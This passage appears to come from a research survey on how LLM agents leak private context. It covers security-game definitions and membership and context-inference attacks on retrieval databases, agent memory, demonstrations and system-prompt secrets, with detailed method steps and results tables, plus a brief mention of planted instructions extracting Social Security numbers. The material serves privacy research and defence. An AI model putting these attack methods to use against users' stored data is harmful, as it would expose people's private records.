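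A less obvious dependence arises even when the agent starts afresh each time, because all k replies share one context. Suppose the assistant's habit of naming Friday first also depends on record 1, Nadia's preference for mornings. Let half of the possible contexts contain record 1, whether or not they contain record 2:

| | Record 2 loaded | Record 2 not loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 loaded | 0.7 | 0.5 |
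| Record 1 not loaded | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The averages are the same as before, and one reply still gives Tom an advantage of 0.20. But if he applies his ten-or-more rule to 25 replies from one context, he flags 59% of the loaded cases and 44% of the others, so his advantage drops to 0.15. It falls towards zero as he collects more replies and raises the threshold in proportion, because he increasingly detects record 1 instead of record 2.

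The four rates in the table are all different, so the replies do contain the answer. A correct attacker works out the probability of the whole series for each possible context before averaging:

Pr(r₁, …, r_k | b) = the sum over c of Pr(c | b) × Pr(r₁ | p₁, c) × … × Pr(r_k | p_k, c).

With enough replies, this attacker approaches certainty. Fairoze and colleagues' algorithm averages over contexts before multiplying. They call it optimal, which is correct for one reply or when the other contents of the context make no difference, but not in general for several replies from a shared context.

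Even when calculated correctly, the advantage can stop growing as replies are added. If the rate without record 2 were always 0.3, and the rate with it were 0.7 or 0.3 equally often, the averages would again be 0.5 and 0.3. Half of the loaded contexts would then have the same rate as the unloaded ones, so no number of replies could raise the advantage above 0.5.

### From yes-or-no questions to values

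One way to reduce an attribute with m possible values to yes-or-no predicates is to number the values from 0 to m − 1 and write each number in binary. The answer to the j-th predicate is yes if the j-th digit is 1. If Nadia's appointment starts on the hour between 9:00 and 16:00, the eight possible times are numbered from 000 to 111. The answers "yes, no, yes" give 101, or five, which stands for 14:00.

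Some of these predicates may be hard to infer. For example, the last one separates 10:00, 12:00, 14:00 and 16:00 from the hours between them, and the assistant's replies may hardly differ between the two groups. An attacker can do better with a decoder that chooses among the values directly, as Fairoze and colleagues did for the ten possible values of each digit.

For training data, Salem and colleagues restate two results from Yeom and colleagues that relate attribute inference to membership inference. Any attribute inference attack can be turned into a membership attack with the same advantage. Conversely, if the attacker knows everything about the record except the attribute, a membership attack can be turned into an attribute attack with 1/m of its advantage, because the new attack tests one of the m possible values at random and usually picks the wrong one.

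### Games in which the agent must disclose something

In other games for agents, the attacker tries to make the agent do something forbidden. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) defines confidentiality through a secret string stored in the data of one tool, such as a cloud drive. The attacker can alter the data in one tool before the agent runs, for example by sending an email with hidden instructions, but cannot change the model or the system prompt. The attacker wins if the exact string appears in a message the attacker can see.

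Evertz and colleagues chose a fixed string because sensitivity is hard to define. A social security number is appropriate in a message to the tax office but sensitive in a message to a shop. Models also often paraphrase what they read, so a judge may struggle to decide whether a reply discloses it, whereas everyone can agree on whether a string appears. They call the result a conservative lower bound, reasoning that an agent that can't protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect anything subtler. A good score is less informative than a bad one, because a secret can affect replies that never contain it.

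In the retrieval game of *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), the challenger picks two customers of a shared service and creates a random marker string, or canary, that belongs to the second. A coin flip determines whether the model receives only what the first customer may see or also the second customer's record, which contains the canary and an instruction to disclose it. A violation occurs when the canary appears in the reply. The attacker is given the canary as an input and never has to guess the coin, so the game tests whether the agent discloses the canary, not whether the attacker has inferred anything.

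In tests of two small models on eight cases each, the canary appeared in 3 of 16 attacked runs without a defence. It appeared in 9 when the researchers added markers around untrusted text and told the model to treat that text as data, and in none when they removed the canary before the model ran. The sample is small, but the last result is expected, since a model is very unlikely to repeat a random string it never received. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a reply without the canary may still depend on the secret, so they also define a broader leakage advantage, |Pr(correct guess) − ½|, for an attacker who guesses which of two inputs the model received. This definition is close to the with-and-without game above, but a perfect score is ½, so scores must be doubled for comparison.

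Villa and colleagues aim for a single game that covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. They call any AI system an AIOracle and assume a predicate φ that says whether a prompt, context and result together are acceptable. The first game has no attacker and measures how often the system behaves acceptably. The second adds an attacker, who wins by causing an unacceptable result. Flags set whether the attacker can see the model, alter the training data or supply the context. Another condition rules out trivial wins, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. The attacker's advantage is the difference between the failure rates in the two games, so if the system fails 10% of the time without an attacker and 30% with one, the advantage is 0.2.

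| Game | What is random | What the attacker controls | What counts as a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairoze and colleagues | Model, context, replies | Prompts from a permitted set | Correct guess about the context |
| Evertz and colleagues | Replies | Data in one tool | Secret string in a visible message |
| Alpay and Alpay, retrieval game | Customers, document, canary, coin | The added record | Canary in the reply |
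| Villa and colleagues | Training data, results | Prompt and, depending on flags, context, training data or both | Result that fails φ |

Villa and colleagues argue that all confidentiality problems reduce to checking φ. That works for a reply that states Nadia's diagnosis, but not for Tom's inference, because "Friday at ten" is an acceptable reply whether or not record 2 is loaded. The leak is the difference in how often the assistant gives that reply in each case, which checking a single result can't detect. Their full game also has no hidden context, because the attacker supplies the context if the relevant flag is set, and otherwise the context is empty.

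### Whether the attacker knows too much

In Fairoze and colleagues' game, the attacker knows the distribution of contexts. Tom doesn't know what Nadia's assistant usually loads, so an advantage measured this way might exaggerate the danger he poses. Jebreel and colleagues make a similar complaint about attacks on training data. They consider an attack contrived if it assumes the attacker knows too much about the target or knows details that are too specific. They count a threat as real only if the attack shifts the attacker's beliefs well beyond what population statistics already suggest.

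Measuring advantage against a suitable baseline addresses part of this concern. Knowing that most people of Nadia's age have no cardiology appointment raises both the attacker's success rate and G, so it gives no advantage by itself. Salem and colleagues add that the advantage at even odds bounds the advantage at any other odds. The precision of a flagged guess still depends on how often the agent loads the record.

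Fairoze and colleagues also point out that their attacker needs less than the formal definition suggests. It writes its own contexts and inserts secrets of its choosing, so it knows the correct label for every training example. It never needs the victim's context or exact system prompt. But what it learns must carry over to the victim's agent, and a poor match can greatly reduce its advantage. Suppose Tom has learned the rates 0.5 and 0.3 from a copy, but Nadia's assistant names Friday first 70% of the time with record 2 and 50% without it. The gap is still 0.20, and an attacker who knew the true rates could reach an advantage of 0.70 from 25 replies by setting the threshold at 16. Tom's threshold is ten, so he almost always answers "loaded" and his advantage is only 0.11.

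A well-informed attacker is therefore a sensible choice for an operator who wants to show that an agent is safe, because if that attacker fails, Tom will too. To estimate the threat from Tom himself, a researcher should restrict the attacker to what Tom could plausibly know.

One objection from Jebreel and colleagues is that a match in a training set rarely proves anything about one person, because other people may share the attributes the attacker knows. This objection is weaker for personal agents. The records in Nadia's store belong to her assistant and are mostly about her, so Tom has little doubt about whose appointment it is.

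### Subtracting what the authorised answer reveals

Nadia wants her assistant to tell Tom when she is free, and a truthful answer has to depend on her appointments. The with-and-without game counts that dependence as a leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes the same problem with a calendar assistant that sends the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. That assistant works as intended, but it violates noninterference, the classical requirement that nothing an observer sees may depend on the secrets.

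Dongol's alternative compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs with different secrets and the same attacker input in which the attacker sees different things. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such leak, an attacker can also make the reference agent reveal a difference between the same two secrets. Suppose an email instructs the agent to send the calendar, and the agent obeys. This doesn't violate the definition, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same information from the reference agent. If the instruction also obtains a password reset code, the agent violates the definition, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

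The reference agent may receive a different input for each pair of secrets, and Dongol shows how much disclosure this can permit. For example, suppose an agent holds a four-digit PIN and is meant to tell a correspondent only whether a guessed PIN is right, but an injected instruction makes it send the PIN itself. The definition accepts this disclosure because, for any two PINs, guessing one of them would distinguish the two, even though the intended answer usually rules out only one PIN in ten thousand. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects the disclosure because it requires a rule for choosing the reference agent's input that depends on the attacker's input and not on the secret.

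The verdict can also depend on what the attacker can observe. In another of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injected instruction tries to send private data in its place. The controls block the attempt unless the data match the approved text. The recipient gets the same message in both cases, so an attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing. But the message arrives one step earlier when the data match, so an attacker who can also time the messages learns whether the private data equal the reply.

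Relative security was designed for injected instructions and doesn't protect against a passive attacker. Tom sends an ordinary request with no injected instruction, so the real agent and the reference agent do the same thing, and anything he infers from the reply counts as part of the task. Dongol also leaves probabilistic guarantees out of scope, but Tom's evidence is all probabilistic.

For passive attackers, the game's definition has to specify what the agent may reveal. Alpay and Alpay do this with a permitted-leakage function L, and they compare only inputs that have the same L. The with-and-without game can do the same by choosing the filler to match. If Tom may know when Nadia is busy, L gives her free and busy hours. The filler for "cardiology appointment on Thursday at 14:00" should then be an entry such as "dental appointment on Thursday at 14:00". Both make her unavailable at the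 same time, so Tom gains no advantage from noticing that the assistant avoids that hour. He gains one only if the replies differ in some other way, perhaps because the assistant is more reluctant to suggest a long meeting after a visit to the cardiologist.

Choosing L is a decision about privacy. If Nadia wants Tom to see only the slot she offers, her other busy hours become secrets too, and the assistant's avoiding Thursday may count as a leak.

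A simpler method is to measure Tom's advantage from the actual reply and subtract his advantage from a bare list of free hours. Alpay and Alpay's comparison with an ideal system, which receives only the permitted information, is a similar subtraction for forbidden outputs. For inference, this subtraction can miss a leak. If the free hours already make "loaded" Tom's best guess and the wording only makes him surer, the difference is zero. Comparing cardiology with dentistry would still detect the wording's effect if it differed between the two.

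## Testing for a known record by questioning the agent

Nadia's co-worker, who can question the team's shared assistant, has an easier task than Tom. If she suspects the store holds a particular record, she can ask about it as often as she likes. The assistant will usually load the record in response if it is there, so she can infer store membership from the answers. Most published membership attacks on retrieval databases and agent memory work this way.

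To measure such an attack, researchers put some records (the members) in the store, keep others (the non-members) out, and ask the agent about both. The answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the store. If the groups differ in subject, as with the appointments and birthdays mentioned earlier, an attack can score well by recognising the topic. If the model was trained on the members but not the non-members, it will answer questions about members better even when the store is empty. Choosing the members at random guards against both problems, because topic and prior knowledge then affect the two groups alike, apart from chance. Prior knowledge can still weaken an attack, since the model will sometimes answer correctly about a record it never received.

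### Retrieval databases

In 2024, Anderson and colleagues quoted a passage to the system, asked whether it appeared in the context, and took "yes" to mean that the database held it. They used 10,000 medical questions from patients and 10,000 emails from the company Enron, and stored a random 8,000 of each in the database. The table shows the rate of "yes" answers for each model.

| Model | Medical, stored | Medical, absent | Email, stored | Email, absent |
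|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 100% | 61% | 100% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 20% | 78% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 10% | 61% | 17% |

Flan output "yes" for every stored passage and for most of the absent ones, so its advantage on the medical data was 0.39, compared with 0.75 for Llama. The false alarms came from the language model rather than from retrieval, which almost never returned an exact match for an absent passage. Because the split was random, neither topic nor prior knowledge can explain the advantages.

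Flan's confidence was higher when its "yes" was correct. A grey-box attacker who could see this confidence found 85% of the stored medical passages with no false alarms. However, the attacker had first trained a classifier on passages already known to be in or out of the same database, which is a strong assumption about prior knowledge.

An operator can tell the model to refuse questions about its context. When Anderson and colleagues did this, Llama's true positive rate on the medical data fell from 95% to 9%. The instruction reduced Flan's true positive rate to 67%, but it also cut the false positive rate from 61% to 2%, so the attacker's advantage rose from 0.39 to 0.65.

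Later attacks avoided asking about the context. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Is Believing*, split each document in two, sent the first part, and measured how closely the reply matched the document using BLEU, which counts the runs of words that two texts share. They combined this with perplexity, which is low when the model assigned high probability to the words it produced. They tested the attack on two collections of trivia questions and answers, with a random 80% of each stored. Across five models, the AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.89. Four methods designed for training data had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.58 on the same systems.

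Much of this signal is unavailable to an ordinary user, because computing perplexity requires token probabilities. In one test, removing perplexity lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. A model may also already know the trivia, which, with a random split, should make the attack look weaker than it would be on private documents. Li, Liu and colleagues report only areas under curves, so their results don't show whether the attack could support a confident accusation.

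Another 2024 attack, by Liu, Zhang and Long, hides some words of the document and asks the system to fill them in. The model can copy the missing words if the database holds the document, but otherwise has to guess them.

The attack in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which its designers named the Interrogation Attack, looks more like ordinary use. Its yes-or-no questions, described earlier, come from a helper model that reads the target document and writes 30 of them. A second helper, also given the document, works out the correct answers. The attacker then puts the questions to the service and computes

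score = (number correct − λ × number of "I don't know" replies) / 30,

where λ is a penalty the attacker chooses. The penalty reflects the fact that "I don't know" is stronger evidence of a missing document than a wrong answer is, because a model with the document would rarely be at a loss. The attacker sets the threshold using documents known to be absent. The whole procedure costs less than two cents per document.

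The researchers compared the four attacks on three collections of scientific and medical abstracts, using four models. Every attacker saw only the text of the replies, and the service paraphrased each query before searching. The direct question produces a single yes or no, so it has no curve, and its accuracy ranged from 52% to 81%. The other ranges in the table cover all twelve combinations of collection and model. The last column gives the share of queries that GPT-4o flagged as attempts to probe the context.

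| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | – | – | 100% |
| Similarity of continuation | 0.680–0.825 | 2–28% | 63% |
| Masked words | 0.710–0.909 | 14–80% | 93% |
| Interrogation Attack | 0.927–0.995 | 26–91% | 1% |

The Interrogation Attack had the best AUC in every case but not always the best true positive rate. With Llama 3.1, the masked-word attack found more members at 1% FPR on two of the three collections. The masked-word attack depends on exact wording, and with Llama it found 75% to 99% of members when the service did not paraphrase queries but only 37% to 80% when it did. At least 98% of the paraphrased queries still retrieved the right document, so the loss came afterwards, when the model had to match the altered sentences to the original.

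In each collection, the researchers picked 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members at random, so topic can't account for the scores. They also removed documents nearly identical to a non-member, because otherwise a document labeled absent could be present as a near-copy. Removing them makes the test easier than it would be on a company's file store, which may hold several drafts of the same contract.

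Llama could answer most of the questions about a collection of Covid research from prior knowledge, with no documents at all. It also correctly answered 23 of the 30 questions about one absent document from a nutrition collection without retrieving anything.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can weaken the attack. Suppose the service correctly answers 93% of questions about stored documents, and treat the answers as independent. If it guesses on questions about absent documents and gets half right, a threshold of 22 correct answers out of 30 keeps the false positive rate just under 1% and identifies over 99% of members. If it can answer 23 in 30 questions correctly without the document, the attacker must raise the threshold to 29 to keep the false positive rate under 1%, and the attack identifies only about 37% of members.

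Irrelevant documents had the opposite effect on Llama. It answered questions about absent documents less well when retrieval had filled its context with unrelated text, which widened the gap between members and non-members. Gemma 2 and Phi-4 scored about the same on absent documents with or without such text.

Thirty questions about one document might attract attention, so newer work tries to use fewer. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 attack on retrieval databases titled *Five Queries Are Enough*. Short records also limit the number of questions. *Riddle Me This!* acknowledges that a text of two or three lines may not contain enough material for 30 different questions, and Record 2 in Nadia's store is only six words long.

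### Agent memory

Chen and colleagues designed their attack, MRMMIA, for records of this length. Suppose Nadia's co-worker wants to know whether the store holds "Cardiology appointment on Thursday at 14:00". The attack has four steps:

1. A helper model writes five questions, each about one detail of the statement, such as the day or the kind of appointment. None of them contains its own answer, and each also asks how the agent knows.
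2. The attacker puts the questions to the agent.
3. The helper model gives each reply a score of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A reply with the wrong detail, or none, gets 0. A reply with the right detail but a missing, vague or inferred reason gets at most 0.33. Higher scores require a reason that matches the candidate statement.
4. The attacker averages the five scores and compares the result with a threshold.

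A grey-box attacker adds the average log-probability of the reply's tokens to each score, and a white-box attacker also adds a score for how closely the best retrieved memory matches the candidate.

Asking for a reason helps expose answers that the agent has inferred from neighbouring memories, as in the earlier credit card example. Without this request, the black-box attack's true positive rate at 1% FPR fell to zero. Adding questions helped up to about five but made little difference beyond that, probably because a short memory has few details to ask about.

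The agent in the tests ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with either Mem0 or MemGPT, two programs that save an agent's memories and retrieve them by similarity. The memories came from three conversation datasets: PerLTQA (16,605 memories from 140 users), LoCoMo (2,541 from 10 users) and MSC (9,824 from 964 pairs of speakers). About half of each set went into the store. Members and non-members came from the same users, so an attack couldn't succeed just by recognising whose store it was. Each cell gives the AUC, then the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, for a black-box attacker.

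| Data and memory software | One general question | Interrogation Attack, five questions | MRMMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerLTQA, Mem0 | 0.89 / 0% | 0.97 / 0% | 0.99 / 72% |
| PerLTQA, MemGPT | 0.91 / 0% | 0.98 / 0% | 0.99 / 77% |
| LoCoMo, Mem0 | 0.78 / 0% | 0.88 / 0% | 0.97 / 45% |
| LoCoMo, MemGPT | 0.81 / 0% | 0.92 / 0% | 0.98 / 57% |
| MSC, Mem0 | 0.97 / 0% | 0.98 / 43% | 0.99 / 84% |
| MSC, MemGPT | 0.98 / 0% | 0.98 / 50% | 1.00 / 91% |

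On LoCoMo with Mem0, the Interrogation Attack had an AUC of 0.88 but identified no members at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% or even 10%. Ties at the top score can produce this result. Suppose 88% of members and 12% of non-members get the top score, and all other records share a lower score. A random member then outscores a random non-member with probability 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.774, and the two tie with probability 0.211. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.88. But the strictest threshold that flags any records flags 12% of non-members, so the attack is useless to an attacker who can accept only a 1% FPR.

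The grey-box results support this explanation. Token probabilities vary continuously, so adding them to the score breaks most ties. On the same data, this raised the Interrogation Attack's true positive rate at 1% FPR from zero to 13.5%, while its AUC rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. The comparison also puts the Interrogation Attack at a disadvantage by giving it five questions instead of its usual 30, which leaves fewer possible scores and more ties.

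MRMMIA is unreliable for an attacker who can tolerate very few false positives. On LoCoMo with Mem0, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found an average of 5.2% of members over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points.

For PerLTQA and LoCoMo, the researchers randomly assigned whole conversations or events to the members or the non-members, so neither topic nor prior knowledge should favour the members. Prior knowledge matters less here because a model can seldom know what a stranger bought last week. But leaving out whole conversations may make the non-members too easy to spot, since the store may then contain nothing on a missing conversation's subject and the agent can reply that it doesn't know. Nadia's co-worker might face a harder case, in which the store has plenty about Nadia's health and lacks only the appointment.

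MSC has a more serious weakness, because the members always came from the first conversation between two people and the non-members from the second. People tend to introduce themselves when they first meet, so the two groups may differ in subject matter. Every attack also scored highest on MSC. Putting the same questions to an agent with an empty memory would show how large this problem is, because any remaining difference between the two groups would have to come from the statements themselves.

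For all three datasets, the researchers wrote the members directly into the store, so the tests skip the stage at which real memory software selects what to keep and how to word it.

Chen and colleagues found that instructing the agent not to reveal, confirm or deny any stored memory did little to stop the attack. On PerLTQA with Mem0, the black-box true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate went from 72% to 69%, well within the variation between runs. The agent was a small model, so this is weak evidence about how well current commercial models would follow such an instruction.

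### Demonstration examples

Attacks on demonstration examples try to determine whether a particular question and its worked answer were in the prompt. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) includes two that need only the generated text. The repeat attack gives the model the first few words of an example and measures how closely the continuation matches the rest. The brainwash attack repeatedly presents the example with a wrong answer and counts the repetitions needed before the model gives that answer. It should need more repetitions if the prompt already contains the example with its correct answer.

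Kulkarni and colleagues retested both attacks on a service that answers questions about a text. The brainwash attack had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.74 against Gemma 2B, a small Google model, but did no better than guessing against Pythia 1.4B, a small open research model. They suspect one reason was that the genuine example came first in the prompt, before all the false copies. Pythia handles only a short context, so the genuine example may have had little effect by the end. The number of records in the context can also matter. In tests of the Interrogation Attack with Llama, the AUC generally fell as the service retrieved more documents per question.

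Kulkarni and colleagues tried a new approach that relies on this service retrieving the demonstration closest to the user's text. Suppose an attacker has a news article, a question about it and the right answer, which appears near the end of the article. The attacker sends the question with only the first five words of the article. If the service's private pool contains the article, those five words may retrieve it along with its answer, which the model can copy. Otherwise, the model has almost no information from which to answer.

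The attacker repeats this with longer and longer beginnings and computes

score = Σ f(answerᵢ, a) / i,

where answerᵢ is the reply after i words, a is the correct answer, and f measures how similar they are in meaning. Dividing by i gives early successes the most weight. A right answer after five words counts ten times as much as one after fifty, by which point the text itself may have supplied it.

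In their other attack, the attacker asks the service for the next word after each beginning of the text. The attacker also runs a reference model whose probabilities are visible, and uses it to learn how the true word's probability varies with how close the predicted word is to it. The attacker then applies that relationship to the service's predictions to estimate the service's hidden probabilities. The attack works only if the service allows one-word replies and lets users format their own input.

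The tests used three sets of questions about encyclopaedia and news articles, online comments and product reviews. The service loaded one demonstration per request, and the attacker had only a paraphrase of each text. The table gives the ranges across the three datasets when the attacker used every possible beginning.

| Model behind the service | Reference-model attack: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR | Answers-only attack: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR |
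|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.88–0.89, 9–17% | 0.79–0.89, 12–27% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.85–0.88, 18–32% | 0.68–0.86, 7–36% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.88–0.90, 20–64% | 0.54–0.57, 2–4% |

Kulkarni and colleagues ran each query twice, once with the record in the pool and once without, which controls for topic better than a random split does. Because the same text serves as both member and non-member, an attacker cannot distinguish the two cases by the text's subject or the model's prior knowledge of it.

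Prior knowledge may explain the weak answers-only results on Gemma 7B, though the study doesn't test this. A larger model may more often know the answer already, in which case it would give the same reply in both runs. On one dataset, the attack on Gemma 7B worked better when it used only the first tenth of each text, with an AUC of 0.73 instead of 0.56.

The true positive rates in the table are less certain than they look. The NewsQA dataset has only 574 queries, so a 1% FPR corresponds to about six false alarms. For what appears to be the same test on NewsQA, the study reports a true positive rate of 17% in one place and 48% in another. The study also tested only small models that always pick the most probable token. A service that loads ten demonstrations, or varies its wording between replies, might be harder to attack.

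### Tables of records, and attackers who can add to the context

*TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of leak in TabPFN. This model receives a table of labelled rows, such as past loan applicants and whether they repaid, and predicts the label of a new row. TabPFN holds the private rows in its context, as an LLM agent does, and its weights stay fixed, but it is neither a language model nor an agent. Its predictions are easier to compare than sentences, so the effect of a single record is easier to isolate.

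To decide whether a particular row was in the context, the attacker builds 128 contexts of their own, half with the row and half without. For each half, they fit a bell curve to a signal in the model's output, such as its confidence in the row's true label. They then measure the same signal in the target's output and use the two curves to estimate the likelihood ratio between the row being present and absent.

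The researchers tested four signals, and the table gives averages over five datasets.

| Signal | What the attacker needs | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the predicted label survives small changes to the row | Labels | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| Confidence in the true label | Probabilities | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| Number of mislabelled copies needed to change the prediction | Labels, and the ability to add rows | 0.81 | 29.7% |
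| Confidence after adding 20 mislabelled copies | Probabilities, and the ability to add rows | 0.96 | 75.4% |

The added copies help because they push the prediction towards the wrong label, while the genuine row, if it is in the context, pushes it towards the true one. Without that row, the model's confidence in the true label falls further, which widens the gap between the two cases.

An attacker can do this only by writing to the context. Nadia's co-worker might be able to do so if the shared assistant saved whatever she told it, whereas Chen and colleagues assume that their attacker can't alter the store.

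The averages hide large differences between datasets. With 20 copies, the true positive rate at 1% FPR was 99.8% for German credit applicants but 15.0% for blood donors. On the blood donor data, adding 10 copies instead of none raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71 but lowered the true positive rate from 1.1% to zero, so a higher AUC again did not mean a more useful attack. The average for the attacker who sees probabilities but adds nothing is also doubtful, since Wahdany and colleagues report it as 9.9% in one table and 17.3% in another. One dataset, on vehicle shapes, accounts for most of the higher figure.

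The attacker compares the same row when it is in a randomly drawn context and when it is not, so topic is not a plausible explanation for these results. The comparison also accounts for how easy the row is to predict from general patterns.

The leak persisted in larger tables. With no added copies, the confidence-based attack identified 10.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate in a dataset of 38,474 electricity records, and 3.8% in a dataset of 48,842 census records.

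Wahdany and colleagues wrote out the German credit rows as text and gave them to Gemini and OLMo to see whether language models leak in the same way. The attack that counts mislabelled copies had an AUC of 0.74 against Gemini and 0.73 against OLMo, compared with 0.88 against TabPFN.

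## Inferring loaded records from ordinary answers

Tom never asks the assistant what it knows about Nadia and can use only its replies. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* (2026) introduced the name "context-inference attacks" for attacks of this kind, in which every request is harmless and nobody tries to trick the model into disclosing anything. A filter that looks for suspicious requests therefore has nothing to detect. The attacker uses a surrogate, a weaker model than the target, to help interpret the target's answers.

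Using only the outputs, the attack succeeded up to 80% of the time against vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and it improved with more queries. With token probabilities, it succeeded up to 100% of the time, including against text-only models. These are best cases, and how impressive they are depends on how many contexts the attacker had to choose among, since an 80% success rate would be modest with two contexts but remarkable with a thousand.

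Fairoze and colleagues did without a surrogate and trained their classifiers on the target model's own replies.

### Fifteen memories of one simulated user

Their experiment with user memories comes closest to Tom's situation. The user and the tasks came from Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, a test of whether assistants share personal facts only where those facts belong. The experiment had four steps:

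1. The researchers took 15 memories of one invented user and put a random selection of them into the context of Claude Opus 4.6.
2. They asked the model for everyday messages, such as a note explaining to a performance review committee why the user's productivity had changed.
3. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to tell from a message whether a given memory had been in the context.
4. They compared it with a judge, the model DeepSeek-R1, which they asked to look for memories that the message stated outright.

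| Method | TPR | FPR | Advantage | TPR at 2.4% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 | 14.0% |
| Judge | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 | 8.2% |

Because the selection was random, the classifier's advantage has to come from the memories' effects on the messages.

At its default threshold, the classifier wrongly flags almost a third of the memories that were not loaded. Two in three flags are correct if a memory is loaded half the time, but fewer than one in five are correct if it is loaded one time in ten. When the classifier is allowed no more false alarms than the judge, its lead shrinks to 14.0% against 8.2%. An attacker like Tom would rarely get more than a hint from one message.

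It is harder to determine how much of the advantage comes from traces that no reader could see. In an example from Fairoze and colleagues, a message mentions four days of leave for court appearances. Both methods detected the memory about the leave, but only the classifier detected a memory that the user had read two books about adoption, which the message never discussed. This example is weak evidence by itself, because a method that flags a third of absent memories will often flag a loaded one by luck.

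The judge was also a strict baseline. Under the original instructions by Mireshghallah and colleagues, it counts a fact only if the message states the entire value, and ignores anything partial or implied. Suppose a memory records that the user spent four days in court, and the message mentions "a difficult spring with the lawyers". A colleague would learn something from that phrase, but the judge would record no leak. Some of the gap between 0.319 and 0.058 may therefore come from content that an attentive human could have found. Scoring the classifier only on messages in which careful readers found no hint of the memory would show how much it detects beyond such content.

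The result covers one user profile, 15 memories and one model version.

### Hidden numbers

Numeric secrets make a cleaner test because an experimenter can list every possible secret and knows how often a random guess would be right. Fairoze and colleagues placed a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number in the system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it, and sent unrelated requests. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. For each model and number length, they drew 1,000 secrets, collected ten replies per secret to each of 18 requests, and kept a tenth of the secrets for testing.

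For two-digit secrets, the best decoder recovered every test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and got 99.5% of individual digits right on GPT-5.4 and 98.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For four-digit secrets, it recovered the whole number 82% of the time on Opus and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% for a random guess. The 82% rate on Opus required follow-up requests for numbers beginning with the digits already guessed. Without them, the rate fell to 44%. On Gemini, the same follow-ups did worse than fixed requests. For eight-digit secrets, the best average was 41% of digits correct on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most of the leakage came from the leading digits.

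The two models that resisted the attacks, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked some information about one- and two-digit numbers, but the decoders recovered numbers of four or more digits no better than chance. The best attack still found the first digit more than 30% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast, even for eight-digit numbers.

All these scores come from the most successful combination of request and decoder, so they describe a well-chosen attack rather than a typical one. For two-digit numbers, the decoder could also learn what each one looked like, because there are only 100 of them and every number in the test had appeared in training. A real attacker could do the same. At four digits, only five of 98 test numbers had appeared in training, so the decoder had to generalise.

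The requests that worked best asked for lists or grids of random numbers, each with as many digits as the secret. Tom has no plausible reason to ask Nadia's assistant for 20 random numbers. Creative writing and conversation showed no detectable leakage of two-digit secrets on any model.

### Removing the digits and shuffling the labels

A decoder could succeed just because the model sometimes writes the secret in its reply. To check, Fairoze and colleagues used 178 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot and put a one-digit secret in the context, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. They first tried to recover the secret by counting the digits in the replies. Then they deleted every digit and tried again using the length of the reply, 22 measures of style, and an embedding of its meaning. xAI had retired both Grok models by then, so the test covered the other six.

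| Model | Digit counts | Length, digits removed | Style, digits removed | Embedding, digits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29% | 71% | 33% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 58% | 36% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 51% | 33% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 55% | 38% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 41% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 11% | 26% | 20% | 20% |

On Claude Opus 4.6, counting digits did not identify the secret significantly more often than guessing, but using the embedding of the digit-free text identified it 61% of the time. Predicting the secret from length alone did better than chance on every model, including GPT-5.4 nano. The replies answered everyday requests, so these results are more relevant to Tom than those from the lists of random numbers, although the secret had only ten possible values.

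The second control repeated the training with the secrets shuffled among the replies. If a decoder had still scored well, the training or scoring procedure would have been at fault, but none of the 42 shuffled versions did significantly better than guessing. Shuffling can't rule out every error. For example, if the researchers had collected the replies for each digit on a different day, a change in the service could have made the replies differ by digit, and shuffling the labels would have hidden that difference too. The study gives no sign that this happened.

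The active attack by Fairoze and colleagues used planted instructions to recover full Social Security numbers from personal agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Why avoiding a value can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the secrecy instruction itself causes the leak, through what they call suppression. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model told to keep a value private produces that value less often than it otherwise would.
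2. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so other outputs become more frequent.
3. The position of the gap depends on the secret.
4. An attacker who knows what the outputs look like for each possible secret, and who sees enough of them, can find the gap.

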